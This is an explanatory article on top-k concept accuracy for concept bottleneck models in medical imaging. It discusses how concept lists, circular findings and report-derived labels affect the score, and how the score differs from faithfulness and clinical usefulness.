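# Top-k concept accuracy and the clinical usefulness of concept-based explanations in medical imaging

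## What a concept-based explanation is and what top-k accuracy measures

A concept-based explanation justifies an image classifier's output by naming features that a person could look for in the same image. In medical imaging, these features are findings, the observations a clinician uses to make a diagnosis, such as a nodule, fluid around the lung, or an enlarged heart. Top-k concept accuracy scores these explanations by the share of an image's recorded findings that appear among the model's k highest-ranked findings, averaged over images. Claiming that clinicians would find the explanations useful requires separate evidence, though some developers have read a high score as a sign that they would.

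Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, give an example in which two models output the same diagnosis with different explanations. The radiologist's report on the X-ray contains the phrase "hilar mass", which means a mass at the hilum, where the airways and large blood vessels enter the lung. The researchers' software extracted two findings from that phrase, "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum" (the mediastinum is the space between the lungs). Both models, XpertXAI and XpertCausal, output "Suspicious Malignancy", meaning possible cancer. XpertXAI's explanation was "Mass, Opacities", and XpertCausal's was "Mass, Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum".

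Both models gave the correct diagnosis. XpertXAI recovered one of the two recorded findings, so its top-2 accuracy on this image is 50%, while XpertCausal recovered both and gets 100%. XpertXAI scored lower because it left out the irregular hilum, not because half of its explanation is false. An opacity is an area that looks whiter than normal lung, and a mass is one kind of opacity, so a radiologist might well accept both terms.

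### From image to findings, from findings to diagnosis

Both models are concept bottleneck models, a design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The first stage takes the image and computes a score for each finding on a fixed list. The second stage computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. If x is the image, g the first stage and f the second, the predicted diagnosis is f(g(x)). The scores are called the "bottleneck" because the image can affect the diagnosis only through them.

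One task in that paper was grading osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. The first stage estimated ten features that radiologists assess, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second stage used those estimates to predict a severity grade. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value, and the second stage then recomputes the grade. Researchers call this an intervention. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from pixels, so a radiologist cannot correct it this way.

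A model that predicts findings first can be at least as accurate as one that doesn't. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues measured a root-mean-square error of 0.418 for their two best bottleneck models and 0.441 for a standard network. On their other task, identifying bird species in photographs, the standard network did better, with an error rate of 17.5% compared with 19.9% for the best bottleneck model.

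The chest X-ray models use 11 findings and six diagnostic labels. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) introduced XpertXAI, whose second stage is a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the scores. XpertCausal's second stage uses a radiologist's table of which diseases produce which findings to infer the probable disease from the findings. Both models have the same network as their first stage, so their lists for the hilar mass differ only because XpertXAI ranks findings by how probable each one is, while XpertCausal ranks them by how much each contributes to the diagnosis.

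### Heatmaps, and findings attached to a finished model

The more familiar kind of explanation in radiology is the heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions that most affected the model's output. It marks a region without naming the finding there. Storås and Sundgaard (2024) point out in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* that a heatmap does not show why an area matters or quantify how much. A bright patch over the hilum could reflect a mass, swollen lymph nodes or the ordinary shadow of a blood vessel.

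Sometimes a heatmap highlights the wrong place. *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024) shows an X-ray with a large mass in the upper right lung. Two popular heatmap methods, LIME and SHAP, missed the mass and highlighted irrelevant regions, some of them outside the lung, while the paper's concept bottleneck model output "Mass". The model's developers chose this image, so it illustrates the difference between the two kinds of explanation but does not measure it. "Mass" also gives no location, so a radiologist cannot tell from the word alone whether the model responded to the mass or to something else in the image.

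Researchers can also link findings to a classifier after it has been trained. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The researcher runs images with and without a finding through the trained classifier and fits a linear rule that separates its internal responses to the two sets. This rule gives a direction in the classifier's internal space that represents the finding. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which a small step in that direction raises the classifier's score for a given diagnosis. TCAV therefore usually describes a group of images, such as all those with severe disease, and doesn't produce the list of findings for each patient that is needed to calculate top-k accuracy.

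TCAV needs less annotation than a bottleneck model. Storås and Sundgaard tried both approaches on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, using six findings such as haemorrhages and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels). TCAV required 45 images with each finding and sets of 45 without it. The bottleneck model required every training image to be labelled with a disease grade and all six findings, and only one of their datasets, with 1,842 images, met that requirement. On test images pooled from several sources, the ordinary classifier graded 81.2% correctly, compared with 24.8% for the six-finding bottleneck model. A version with only four findings, for which more annotated images existed, reached 71.9%. Storås and Sundgaard attributed the poor result to the small and uniform training set. This is consistent with the knee X-ray results, where annotations were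 plentiful and the bottleneck did not hurt performance.

### The score

Let G_i be the set of findings recorded as present in image i, and T_i the set of the k findings that the model ranks highest for that image. Over N images,

$$\text{top-}k\ \text{concept accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|T_i \cap G_i|}{|G_i|}$$

The numerator counts the recorded findings that are on the list, and the denominator counts all the recorded findings. For the hilar mass, G has two members, and the two models score 1/2 and 2/2. A third model in the same example, a variant of XpertCausal that learned its links between diseases and findings from data alone, output "Nodular Disease, Mass" and also scores 1/2. The formula ignores order within the top k, so it does not matter that "Mass" came second on this model's list and first on XpertXAI's. The formula also works for a normal X-ray, because "Unremarkable"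 is one of the 11 findings and so G is not empty.

The 2024 paper called this quantity "accuracy" and defined it as the proportion of ground-truth concepts captured by the k highest-scoring ones. The name can mislead, because accuracy ordinarily means the share of all answers that are correct, and a reader could take 90% to mean that nine in ten listed findings are really there. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines and recommender systems, have long called the same quantity recall at k. *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) uses the identical formula for a system that suggests references to an author, with a query in place of the image and the papers that belong in the bibliography in place of the recorded findings. "Concept accuracy" without the "top-k" is a different measure. Koh and colleagues use it for how well the model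 predicts each finding, averaged over the findings, with no ranked list.

Recall never falls as the list gets longer. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that it reaches 100% once k equals the number of items, so any model with 11 findings, however bad, has a top-11 accuracy of 100%. Scores can rise sharply well before that point. In 2024, Rafferty and colleagues reported that a single model with 28 findings scored 27.3% at k = 1, 74.9% at k = 5 and 88.1% at k = 10. A top-k figure therefore means little without k and the length of the full list, and variants and baselines of the score further complicate comparisons.

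### Plausibility, faithfulness and clinical usefulness

People who ask whether an explanation is good may mean any of three properties. One is plausibility, which is how closely the explanation agrees with what a clinician would say about the image. XpertCausal's "Mass, Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum" is plausible because the radiologist wrote "hilar mass".

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what the model's diagnosis depended on. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes models that detected pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by recognizing the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. Suppose such a model came with the explanation "absent lung markings", a textbook sign of pneumothorax. A radiologist would find this plausible, but it would be unfaithful because the model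 relied on the drain. The explanation "chest drain" would be faithful but would seem absurd to a radiologist looking for signs of disease. The review calls the plausible but unfaithful case more worrying, since nobody can tell it from a faithful explanation by looking at it.

An explanation is clinically useful if clinicians make better decisions with it than without it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which heatmaps, which highlight parts of the image, did not improve how accurately ten radiologists detected lesions on prostate MRI scans. In another study in the review, seven radiologists used interactive concept-based explanations, and the researchers reported positive results for the accuracy of their scores on PI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for prostate cancer. Both studies measured the radiologists'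 own performance, but the groups were very small and the designs differed, so together they are weak evidence that concept-based explanations are more useful than heatmaps.

To test whether an explanation helps, a study has to compare advice that includes the explanation with the same advice without it. In an experiment outside medicine, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent. Participants were right 76% of the time unaided, 81% with the model's answer alone, and 83% with the answer and the concepts behind it. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would credit the explanation with a gain that came mostly from the answer.

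Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping these properties apart, and their advice also applies to images. They wrote that scoring an explanation against human labels pushes the evaluation towards plausibility, because the labels encode what people think the model should have used. They also warned against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. They imagined a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

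Of these three properties, top-k accuracy directly measures only plausibility. Its formula compares the listed findings with the recorded ones and includes neither the diagnosis nor a clinician's decision. Replacing XpertXAI's decision tree with random guesses would not change its top-k accuracy, because its list comes from the first stage alone. XpertCausal's ranking does use the second stage, but the score still only measures how well the resulting list matches the report. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that plausibility metrics treat faithful explanations of flawed models unfairly. In the pneumothorax case, the faithful explanation, "chest drain", would score zero if the recorded finding were "absent lung markings", while the misleading explanation would score 100%.

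Jacovi and Goldberg treat any claim that a model is faithful by construction as a hypothesis to test. This includes the claim that a bottleneck model is faithful because its diagnosis can only come from the findings. The design guarantees that the diagnosis depends on the number labelled "absent lung markings", but that number may track drains instead, and the two findings displayed may not be the ones that influenced the diagnosis.

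In two papers, Rafferty and colleagues linked overlap to usefulness without testing whether clinicians diagnosed better with the lists. In 2024 they wrote that they wanted high accuracy from the top few concepts to maintain the "clinical usefulness" of the explanations, and in 2025 they inferred from closer agreement with clinical data that XpertXAI was more usable for medical professionals. The 2026 paper is more careful and describes a formal radiologist evaluation of whether the explanations are useful, trustworthy and actionable as an important next step.

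Studies with clinicians often report trust or reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking users what they think of a system, while reliance is whether users follow the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, and that following advice is only appropriate when the advice is right. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported trust correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in their behaviour.

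A favourable questionnaire is weak evidence about what doctors will do. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten nuclear medicine radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI assistant. All three kinds of explanation, including concept-based ones, made them more willing to adopt it. Their ratings reflect their attitude to the assistant, and could have been the same whether or not the explanations improved their staging.

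## Choosing the list of findings the model can name

A concept bottleneck model can name only the findings that its developers listed before training it, and the choice of list strongly affects top-k accuracy. In a 2024 study of lung cancer detection, Rafferty and colleagues sorted 28 findings into six groups, which raised top-1 accuracy from 27.3% to 97.1% with the same X-rays and reports.

### From 28 findings to six

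The researchers took their images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,827 chest X-rays with radiologists' written reports. They used all 1,187 standard frontal X-rays labelled "Lung Lesion", which they treated as cancer, and an equal number of randomly chosen healthy ones. A consultant radiologist read a random sample of 100 reports and marked the phrases that someone diagnosing by eye would have used. Removing duplicates and irrelevant phrases left 28 findings, 24 indicating cancer and four indicating a healthy scan. The researchers then used software to search every report for these phrases, and trained the first stage of the model to predict the findings from the X-rays.

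This model had to list five findings to capture 74.9% of those recorded, so the radiologist sorted the 28 findings into six categories that medical students learn for reading chest X-rays: Mass, Nodule, Irregular Hilum, Irregular Lung Parenchyma (the lung tissue itself), Irregular Mediastinum and Unremarkable. A new model trained on these categories reached 97.1% with its top-ranked category alone.

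The diagnoses improved too. In the table below, precision is the share of X-rays the model flagged as cancer that were labelled cancerous, recall is the share of X-rays labelled cancerous that the model flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Both bottleneck models use a decision tree as their second stage.

| Score | 28 findings | Six groups | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 concept accuracy | 27.3% | 97.1% | not applicable |
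| Precision | 0.824 | 0.950 | 0.849 |
| Recall | 0.700 | 0.934 | 0.721 |
| F1 | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.780 |

The decision tree did slightly worse than the ordinary network with 28 findings and much better with six groups. The researchers also tried two second stages more complex than the tree. With 28 findings, only 51% of the X-rays flagged by one and 53% of those flagged by the other were cancerous, which is hardly better than flagging every image in a dataset where half are cancerous. With six groups, both had an F1 of about 0.94.

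All these numbers come from the first version of the paper, dated March 2024. The researchers revised it in March 2025 under the title *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection*, named the model ClinicXAI and added tests of how well it withstands deliberately altered images.

### What merging repairs and what it discards

Some of the gain in top-1 accuracy comes from the scoring formula. One cancerous X-ray in the paper had two recorded findings, "Mass" and "Lung Cancer". The 28-finding model ranked one of them first and the other third, with an incorrect "Hilar Mass" in between. Its top-1 score on this image was 50%, the highest possible, because one name cannot match two recorded findings. The radiologist's grouping puts both findings in the Mass group, which leaves only one to match. The six-group model ranked "Mass" first and scored 100%, although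 the 28-finding model's top answer was also correct.

Merging also removed distinctions that no radiologist would care about. The original list treated "nodular density", "nodular densities", "nodular opacity", "nodular opacities", "nodular opacification" and "nodule" as six different findings. A model that answered "nodular opacity" when the report had the plural got no credit. The long list also spread 1,187 cancerous X-rays over 24 findings, which left few training examples for the rarer ones. Rafferty and colleagues attributed the improvement to fixing this redundancy and sparsity.

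Easier guessing from a shorter list also can't explain the whole increase. One group out of six is 17% of the list and five findings out of 28 is 18%, so a random guesser would have nearly the same chance with either. The trained models scored 97.1% with six groups and 74.9% with 28 findings. Converting the 28-finding model's answers to the six groups and scoring them again would help to separate the remaining causes. Any gain would come from the way findings are counted, and the rest of the difference from better training. The higher F1 suggests that training did improve, since the diagnosis score doesn't depend on how findings are counted.

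The grouping discarded useful information along with the duplicates. The Mass group includes "apical opacity", which places the abnormality at the top of the lung, and "cavitary lesion", which means it is hollow. A hollow lesion can be a sign of tuberculosis or an abscess as well as cancer, so a clinician would want to know about it. Irregular Hilum covers both a mass at the hilum and swollen lymph nodes there, so a model can confuse the two without lowering its six-group score. A list with only "abnormal" and "normal" would probably score very well but would give a clinician no information beyond the diagnosis.

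Developers can remove synonyms without losing this detail. The ConceptCLIP model, described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026), takes its findings from the Unified Medical Language System, a reference work that gives synonymous medical terms a shared identifier. A list built this way could treat different wordings for a nodule as one finding and still keep "cavitary lesion" separate from "mass". Developers could also keep some of the detail by scoring the groups while showing clinicians the specific finding.

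### Findings that repeat the diagnosis

Some findings restate the diagnosis they are supposed to explain. Seven of the original 28 are names for a tumour or for cancer that has spread, including "Lung cancer", "Carcinoma" and "Metastatic disease". Another four, such as "Normal" and "Lungs clear", mean that the scan is healthy. If the model gives "Lung cancer" as its reason for diagnosing cancer, the clinician learns nothing about what is in the image.

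Merging made these findings harder to notice. Four of the eight phrases in the Mass group are names for tumours, and Irregular Lung Parenchyma consists entirely of "pulmonary metastasis", "carcinomatosis" and "metastatic disease". Its name sounds like a description of lung tissue, but the model learned it from reports that already contained a diagnosis of metastatic cancer. Even "Mass" is a nearly circular explanation for a cancer prediction in this dataset, because the cancerous images are those labelled "Lung Lesion" and a lung mass is a lesion by definition. The clinician does at least learn from it what kind of lesion to look for.

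Circular findings can raise a score considerably, as the healthy half of the dataset shows. Rafferty and colleagues compared their model with CXR-LLaVA, which writes a report from a chest X-ray, by searching its reports for the same findings. CXR-LLaVA captured 72.6% of the recorded findings over the whole dataset but only 48.3% on cancerous X-rays. Since the two halves are equal in size, it must have captured about 97% on the healthy X-rays, where the only recorded finding was that nothing was wrong. Many of its reports on cancerous X-rays missed the cancer and discussed air around the lung or an enlarged heart. Neither was on the list of findings, so mentioning them could not raise its score even when they were present.

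In 2025, XpertXAI extended the method from lung cancer to several chest conditions, using a list of 17 findings. In 2026, a radiologist grouped closely related findings to produce the 11 that XpertCausal uses. Because the lists differ, scores from the three years are not directly comparable, even at the same k.

The list of 11 findings still includes circular ones. Rafferty and colleagues publish the radiologist's table of links between findings and diagnoses, in which "Unremarkable" is linked only to "No Relevant Finding", and "Infection" only to "Pneumonia", which is itself a lung infection. The first stage predicts "Unremarkable" better than any other finding. Its AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random image with the finding higher than one without it, is 0.91 for "Unremarkable" and 0.72 for "Consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

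A finding can be linked to a single diagnosis without being circular. In the same table, "Enlarged Heart" is linked only to cardiac failure, yet a radiologist can measure the heart on an X-ray without deciding whether it is failing. "Infection", however, is already a conclusion about the cause of what the radiologist sees.

Some medical specialties already have lists that separate findings from diagnoses. BI-RADS, the standard system for reporting breast scans, has terms for the shape and margins of a lump, which radiologists use to decide how suspicious it is. Harmanani (2026) converted the system into separate guidelines for reporting and diagnosis when preparing text for an AI model. A spiculated margin, one with spikes radiating outwards, is a worrying sign, but the term describes how the lump looks, and the diagnosis is made in a later step.

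### Lists that a machine proposes

An expert's list is short and uses familiar words, but it depends heavily on the expert. In Rafferty and colleagues' study, a single radiologist defined the 11 findings and their links to diagnoses. They acknowledge this, but argue that the findings are standard and that one radiologist normally reports an X-ray anyway. This only partly answers the concern, because two radiologists could write almost the same report and still disagree about which findings to merge.

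Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, instead used a language model to extract a list of 368,294 short observations from chest X-ray reports. A second model scored how well each image matched each observation. In a test described in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* on the work, three radiologists rated the ten most influential observations for each of 13 labels. On average, they judged 89.8% directly relevant to the label. They considered the rest genuine findings that were not specific to it, and classed none as artefacts.

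For one label, enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the heart and the structures around it), the radiologists judged only 20% of the influential observations relevant. Most described atelectasis, which is collapsed lung tissue. The two conditions often occurred together in the training data, and the classifier had learned to use atelectasis as a sign of enlarged cardiomediastinum. Han and colleagues then kept only the 49,167 observations that concerned the mediastinum and refitted the final layer, which raised the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.784. A short expert list for this diagnosis would probably have left out atelectasis, making the problem harder for the developers to notice.

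The relevance ratings don't rule out circular findings, however, because the radiologists could rate an observation as relevant, non-specific or an artefact, but not as a repeat of the label. Cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart, so any observation that the heart is enlarged would count as relevant. The radiologists gave all the observations for cardiomegaly the top rating.

Many machine-proposed findings also cannot be seen in a single image. The supplement to *CLEAR* (2026) lists observations selected for a concept bottleneck model, and more than half describe a change since an earlier scan, for example "Left lower lung atelectasis has worsened". Another describes a spinal deformity as "at least a year old". A model that receives one X-ray cannot observe either, and at best can learn what such patients' X-rays tend to look like. The researchers reported that phrases such as "compared to"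 appear in only 0.40% of extracted observations, but "worsened" implies a comparison without using such a phrase. The supplement also contains duplicates, with five observations describing an enlarged heart in slightly different words.

Another approach is to discover visual patterns first and name them afterwards. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with thousands of unnamed patterns that a neural network has found in images. It adds them to a bottleneck one at a time, each time choosing the pattern that best accounts for the remaining disagreement with an ordinary classifier. On three sets of everyday photographs, the bottleneck reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 patterns or fewer. For classifying skin lesions into seven types, it needed 135 patterns to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%. The researchers attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes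 and a weak original classifier.

A clinician could hardly check 135 patterns for each patient, although the method can use fewer for easy images. Calculating top-k accuracy for such a list requires someone to name the patterns and record which images contain them. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the automatically generated names. They also warn that their method will reproduce any shortcut the original classifier relies on, because the method selects patterns for agreement with that classifier, not for medical correctness.

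Expert and machine lists can be combined. In *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) start with expert-annotated findings and add others from a bank built from medical literature. They report better detection of findings and better diagnosis than earlier methods. They keep the expert findings because, they argue, concepts discovered automatically or written by language models often differ from the evidence doctors use. The *CLEAR* supplement supports this, but the atelectasis case is a good argument for letting a machine propose additions that an expert then reviews.

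### Checking a list before using it

A reviewer can test whether a finding is visible by showing a clinician one image, without the report or the patient's history, and asking whether the finding is present. "Worsened" fails this test because a single image can't show change. "Metastatic disease" may fail too, because a radiologist often needs to know about a tumour elsewhere in the body before using the term.

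Findings should also be distinct. Two names that by definition apply to the same images should be merged, but names that only tend to occur together, such as atelectasis and an enlarged mediastinum, should stay separate. A single word can also be ambiguous. When Rafferty and colleagues let a version of their 2026 model learn its own links, it connected "Unremarkable" with pneumothorax, suspected malignancy and cardiac failure, possibly because a report on a collapsed lung may still call the heart unremarkable. If so, the list would need separate entries for "unremarkable heart" and "unremarkable scan".

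Developers can catch circular findings by asking whether a clinician could record each one before reaching a diagnosis. If they want to keep "Unremarkable" for display, they can publish a second score without it. That score has to exclude healthy X-rays, because they would have no recorded findings left and the formula would divide by zero.

The list must also contain enough information to decide between the diagnoses. In the 2026 table, for instance, "Opacities" has weak links to malignancy, pneumonia and cardiac failure, and no strong links. The second stage cannot distinguish two patients whose only recorded finding is "Opacities", even if one has pneumonia and the other has cancer. Developers can test the list by giving the second stage the recorded findings instead of the predicted ones. If it still diagnoses poorly, either the list is missing something or the second stage is not using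 it well. Developers should remove the circular findings before running this test, because a list that includes "Lung cancer" will seem complete for diagnosing lung cancer whatever else is missing.

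## Labelling images with the findings clinicians see

Calculating top-k accuracy requires a record of which findings are present in each image. Developers either use software to extract the findings from radiologists' reports or ask clinicians to label the images. Both methods produce errors, and a correct answer from a model can be counted as wrong when the record is wrong.

### Extracting findings from reports

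Rafferty and colleagues extracted the findings for XpertXAI from the reports in MIMIC-CXR, and later used the same method for XpertCausal. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a real report that illustrates the steps. The patient had Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and had developed a fever. The doctor who requested the X-ray wanted to check for pneumonia.

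The software first keeps only the Findings section, where the radiologist describes the image, and the Impression, a short summary of what matters. This removes the request to check for pneumonia, which is not evidence that the patient has it. The software then removes punctuation and filler words and searches for phrases from a radiologist's list. In this report it would find consolidation, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax and pneumonia. It discards all four because the radiologist mentioned them only to rule them out, in sentences such as "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The radiologist did describe an abnormal mediastinum and hilum. If the phrase list covers that wording, the result for XpertCausal is a row of 11 numbers, with a 1 for "Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum" and a 0 for every other finding.

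The radiologist needed only about 20 minutes to list the findings for XpertXAI's six diagnoses, and the software could then label all 35,893 X-rays in the dataset.

Rafferty and colleagues argue that their extraction gives fewer false positives because it takes negated mentions into account, but neither their 2025 paper nor their 2026 paper reports how often it is wrong. Rules for recognising negation do not guarantee correct labels. CheXpert, the program that produced MIMIC-CXR's original labels, has such rules and still marked the lymphoma patient as having pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review the public labels for a sample of images from MIMIC-CXR and one other collection, and found substantial disagreement.

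Extraction errors can be hard to notice, because Rafferty and colleagues took the diagnoses for XpertCausal from the same reports as the findings. One misread sentence could produce both a false "Consolidation" and a false "Pneumonia", and the two labels would seem to confirm each other. Yes/no labels also cannot record uncertainty. If a radiologist writes that an X-ray "cannot exclude" mild fluid in the lungs, the software must still record yes or no.

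### What the reports leave out

Even perfect extraction recovers only what the radiologist wrote. In the lymphoma case, the radiologist described the abnormal mediastinum in the Findings but left it out of the Impression, presumably because the patient's doctors already knew about it. Software that read only the Impression would record nothing abnormal on this X-ray.

Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, measured how much this matters on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists labelled the images by majority vote without seeing the reports, and another labelled the Impression sections of the reports without seeing the images. The five radiologists found an enlarged heart on 151 X-rays, but the report label was negative for 101 of these. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements explained that intensive care patients have many X-rays in a row, and that colleagues often don't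 mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. Reading the Findings section as well, as Rafferty and colleagues do, recovers some of these cases, but not those where the report never mentions the enlarged heart.

Suppose an X-ray shows both an enlarged heart and an opacity, but the report mentions only the opacity. If a model ranks "Enlarged Heart" first and "Opacities" second, its top-1 accuracy is 0%, even though its first label is correct. Its top-2 accuracy is 100%, because extra findings lower the score only by taking up places on the list. Omissions from reports therefore distort the score most when k is small.

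Reports can also contain findings that a reader could not get from the image alone. On 65 of the 500 X-rays, the report reader recorded a pleural effusion and the image readers did not. The reporting radiologists had earlier scans and often wrote that an effusion had "decreased" when the remaining fluid was too faint to identify from the latest image alone. A report may also cover several views. The lymphoma patient had a frontal and a side X-ray, but XpertXAI receives only the frontal one, so it would lose points for missing a finding visible only from the side.

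*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar comparison on 1,000 chest X-rays. Radiologists who looked at the images found 121 enlarged hearts and 186 foreign bodies or medical devices, while radiologists who read the reports found 37 and 81. Most disagreements arose because the reporting radiologist had left out findings that would not change the patient's care, such as catheters, age-related changes in the spine, and anything unchanged since the previous image. Labelling the reports with software, CheXpert, introduced more errors. It found 240 enlarged hearts in the reports where the radiologists had found 37, and the radiologists agreed with only 13% of its positive labels.

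The two groups of radiologists agreed on whether an X-ray was abnormal at all in 567 of the 1,000 cases. To interpret this number, one has to know how often they would have agreed by chance. The image readers called 728 X-rays abnormal and the report readers 683, so if each group had assigned its labels at random, they would have been expected to agree on about 583. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two readers, makes this correction:

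$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. With p_o = 0.567 and p_e = 0.583, kappa is about −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Olatunji and colleagues reported the same comparison as an F1 score of 0.69, which looks much better because both groups called most of the X-rays abnormal. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult X-rays, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones.

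In Jain and colleagues' data, the average kappa between report labels and image labels was 0.31 to 0.43, depending on how uncertain labels were counted. Part of the disagreement came from the instructions. The report reader marked only the most specific finding, so if a report mentioned fluid in the lungs, the reader left "Lung Opacity" blank, while the image readers marked both. This does not explain the missing labels for enlarged hearts, because those were already the more specific labels.

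### Labelling the images directly

When clinicians label the images themselves, the labels don't depend on what a colleague chose to write down. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, recruited 14 dermatologists to label 3,611 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin). Each image showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole), confirmed by biopsy. The dermatologists chose from a list of 18 criteria, ten typical of melanoma and eight of nevi, and outlined where on the lesion they saw each one. One dermatologist labelled every image and the other 13 labelled 200 to 300 lesions each, so that every lesion had at least two annotators. The researchers counted a criterion as present if any annotator had chosen it.

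Chanda and colleagues gave the annotators the diagnosis and asked them to explain it, to avoid having to discard labels based on a misdiagnosis. But a dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may find melanoma criteria they would otherwise have missed. One criterion, "melanoma simulator", is circular, as "Lung cancer" was in the original chest X-ray list. A melanoma simulator is a nevus that looks like a melanoma, so a dermatologist can use the term only after ruling melanoma out.

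One annotator chose "melanoma simulator" for most of the nevi. The annotator was presumably the dermatologist who labelled every image, since nobody else saw most of them. The label became the model's most common explanation for a nevus, and many of the clinicians who later tested the model disagreed with it. Merging the annotations by union made the problem worse, because a second annotator could add criteria but not remove this one. Top-k accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the same dermatologists labelled the test images, so predicting "melanoma simulator" for nevi would have raised the model's score.

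Many datasets have only one annotator, so nobody can tell how many of the labels a second annotator would change. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues used 1,875 breast ultrasound images. A single radiologist had labelled each lump with 15 terms from BI-RADS. Five of the terms describe the lump's margin (circumscribed, indistinct, angular, microlobulated or spiculated), one describes its shape, and four describe how bright or uniform it looks. The others cover shadowing or brightening behind the lump, a surrounding halo, thickened skin and calcium deposits.

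A single annotator can label the same images more than once to check that their labels are consistent. *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis* describes an observer who assessed 264 breast masses three times over several months, in a new random order each time. This doesn't test whether the labels are correct, since an annotator who makes the same mistake every time is still consistent.

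Some researchers try to train models without image labels. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on estimates of how common each finding is in each disease, for example that 97% of melanomas have an atypical pigment network. On a set of 200 skin images, its F1 score for the findings was 69%, compared with 75% for a model trained on image labels. The method saves work in training, but testing the model's explanations still requires labels for each image, which clinicians had already provided for these 200.

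### How far clinicians agree about a skin lesion

Chanda and colleagues also measured how often clinicians choose the same criteria. In the first part of their study with clinicians, participants diagnosed lesions without any help from the model and picked criteria from the same list to explain their diagnoses. The researchers compared the choices with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. For two sets of criteria A and B,

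$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice coefficient is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Suppose one clinician chooses grey patterns, white lines and black dots at the edge of a lesion, and another chooses grey patterns and blood vessels of varied shapes. The lists contain three and two criteria and share one, so the coefficient is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. Top-k accuracy would be 33% if the first clinician's list counted as the truth, because the second clinician chose one of its three criteria, and 50% if the second clinician's list did, because the first chose one of its two. The Dice coefficient is the same in both directions, and it falls when either clinician adds a criterion that the other did not choose.

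Across 5,165 pairs of clinicians looking at the same image, the average overlap between their lists of criteria was 0.28. The median was close to zero, and because the lists were so short, this means that about half the pairs had no criterion in common. The average overlap between the model and the clinicians was 0.27.

Chanda and colleagues call this "strong alignment" because the model's explanations match a clinician's about as well as another clinician's do, and they argue it would be unfair to ask for more. That is a good reason not to call 0.27 a failure, but it doesn't make the alignment strong, because the clinicians' explanations were not strongly aligned with one another.

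Equal averages can also reflect different kinds of disagreement. Two dermatologists may differ because each lists only the criteria that seem most important, in which case both lists could be correct. The model differed from the clinicians partly because it kept giving "melanoma simulator" as a reason, which Chanda and colleagues describe as a mistake humans wouldn't make. The overlap was 0.46 when the model and the clinician both diagnosed melanoma, but only 0.23 when both diagnosed a nevus.

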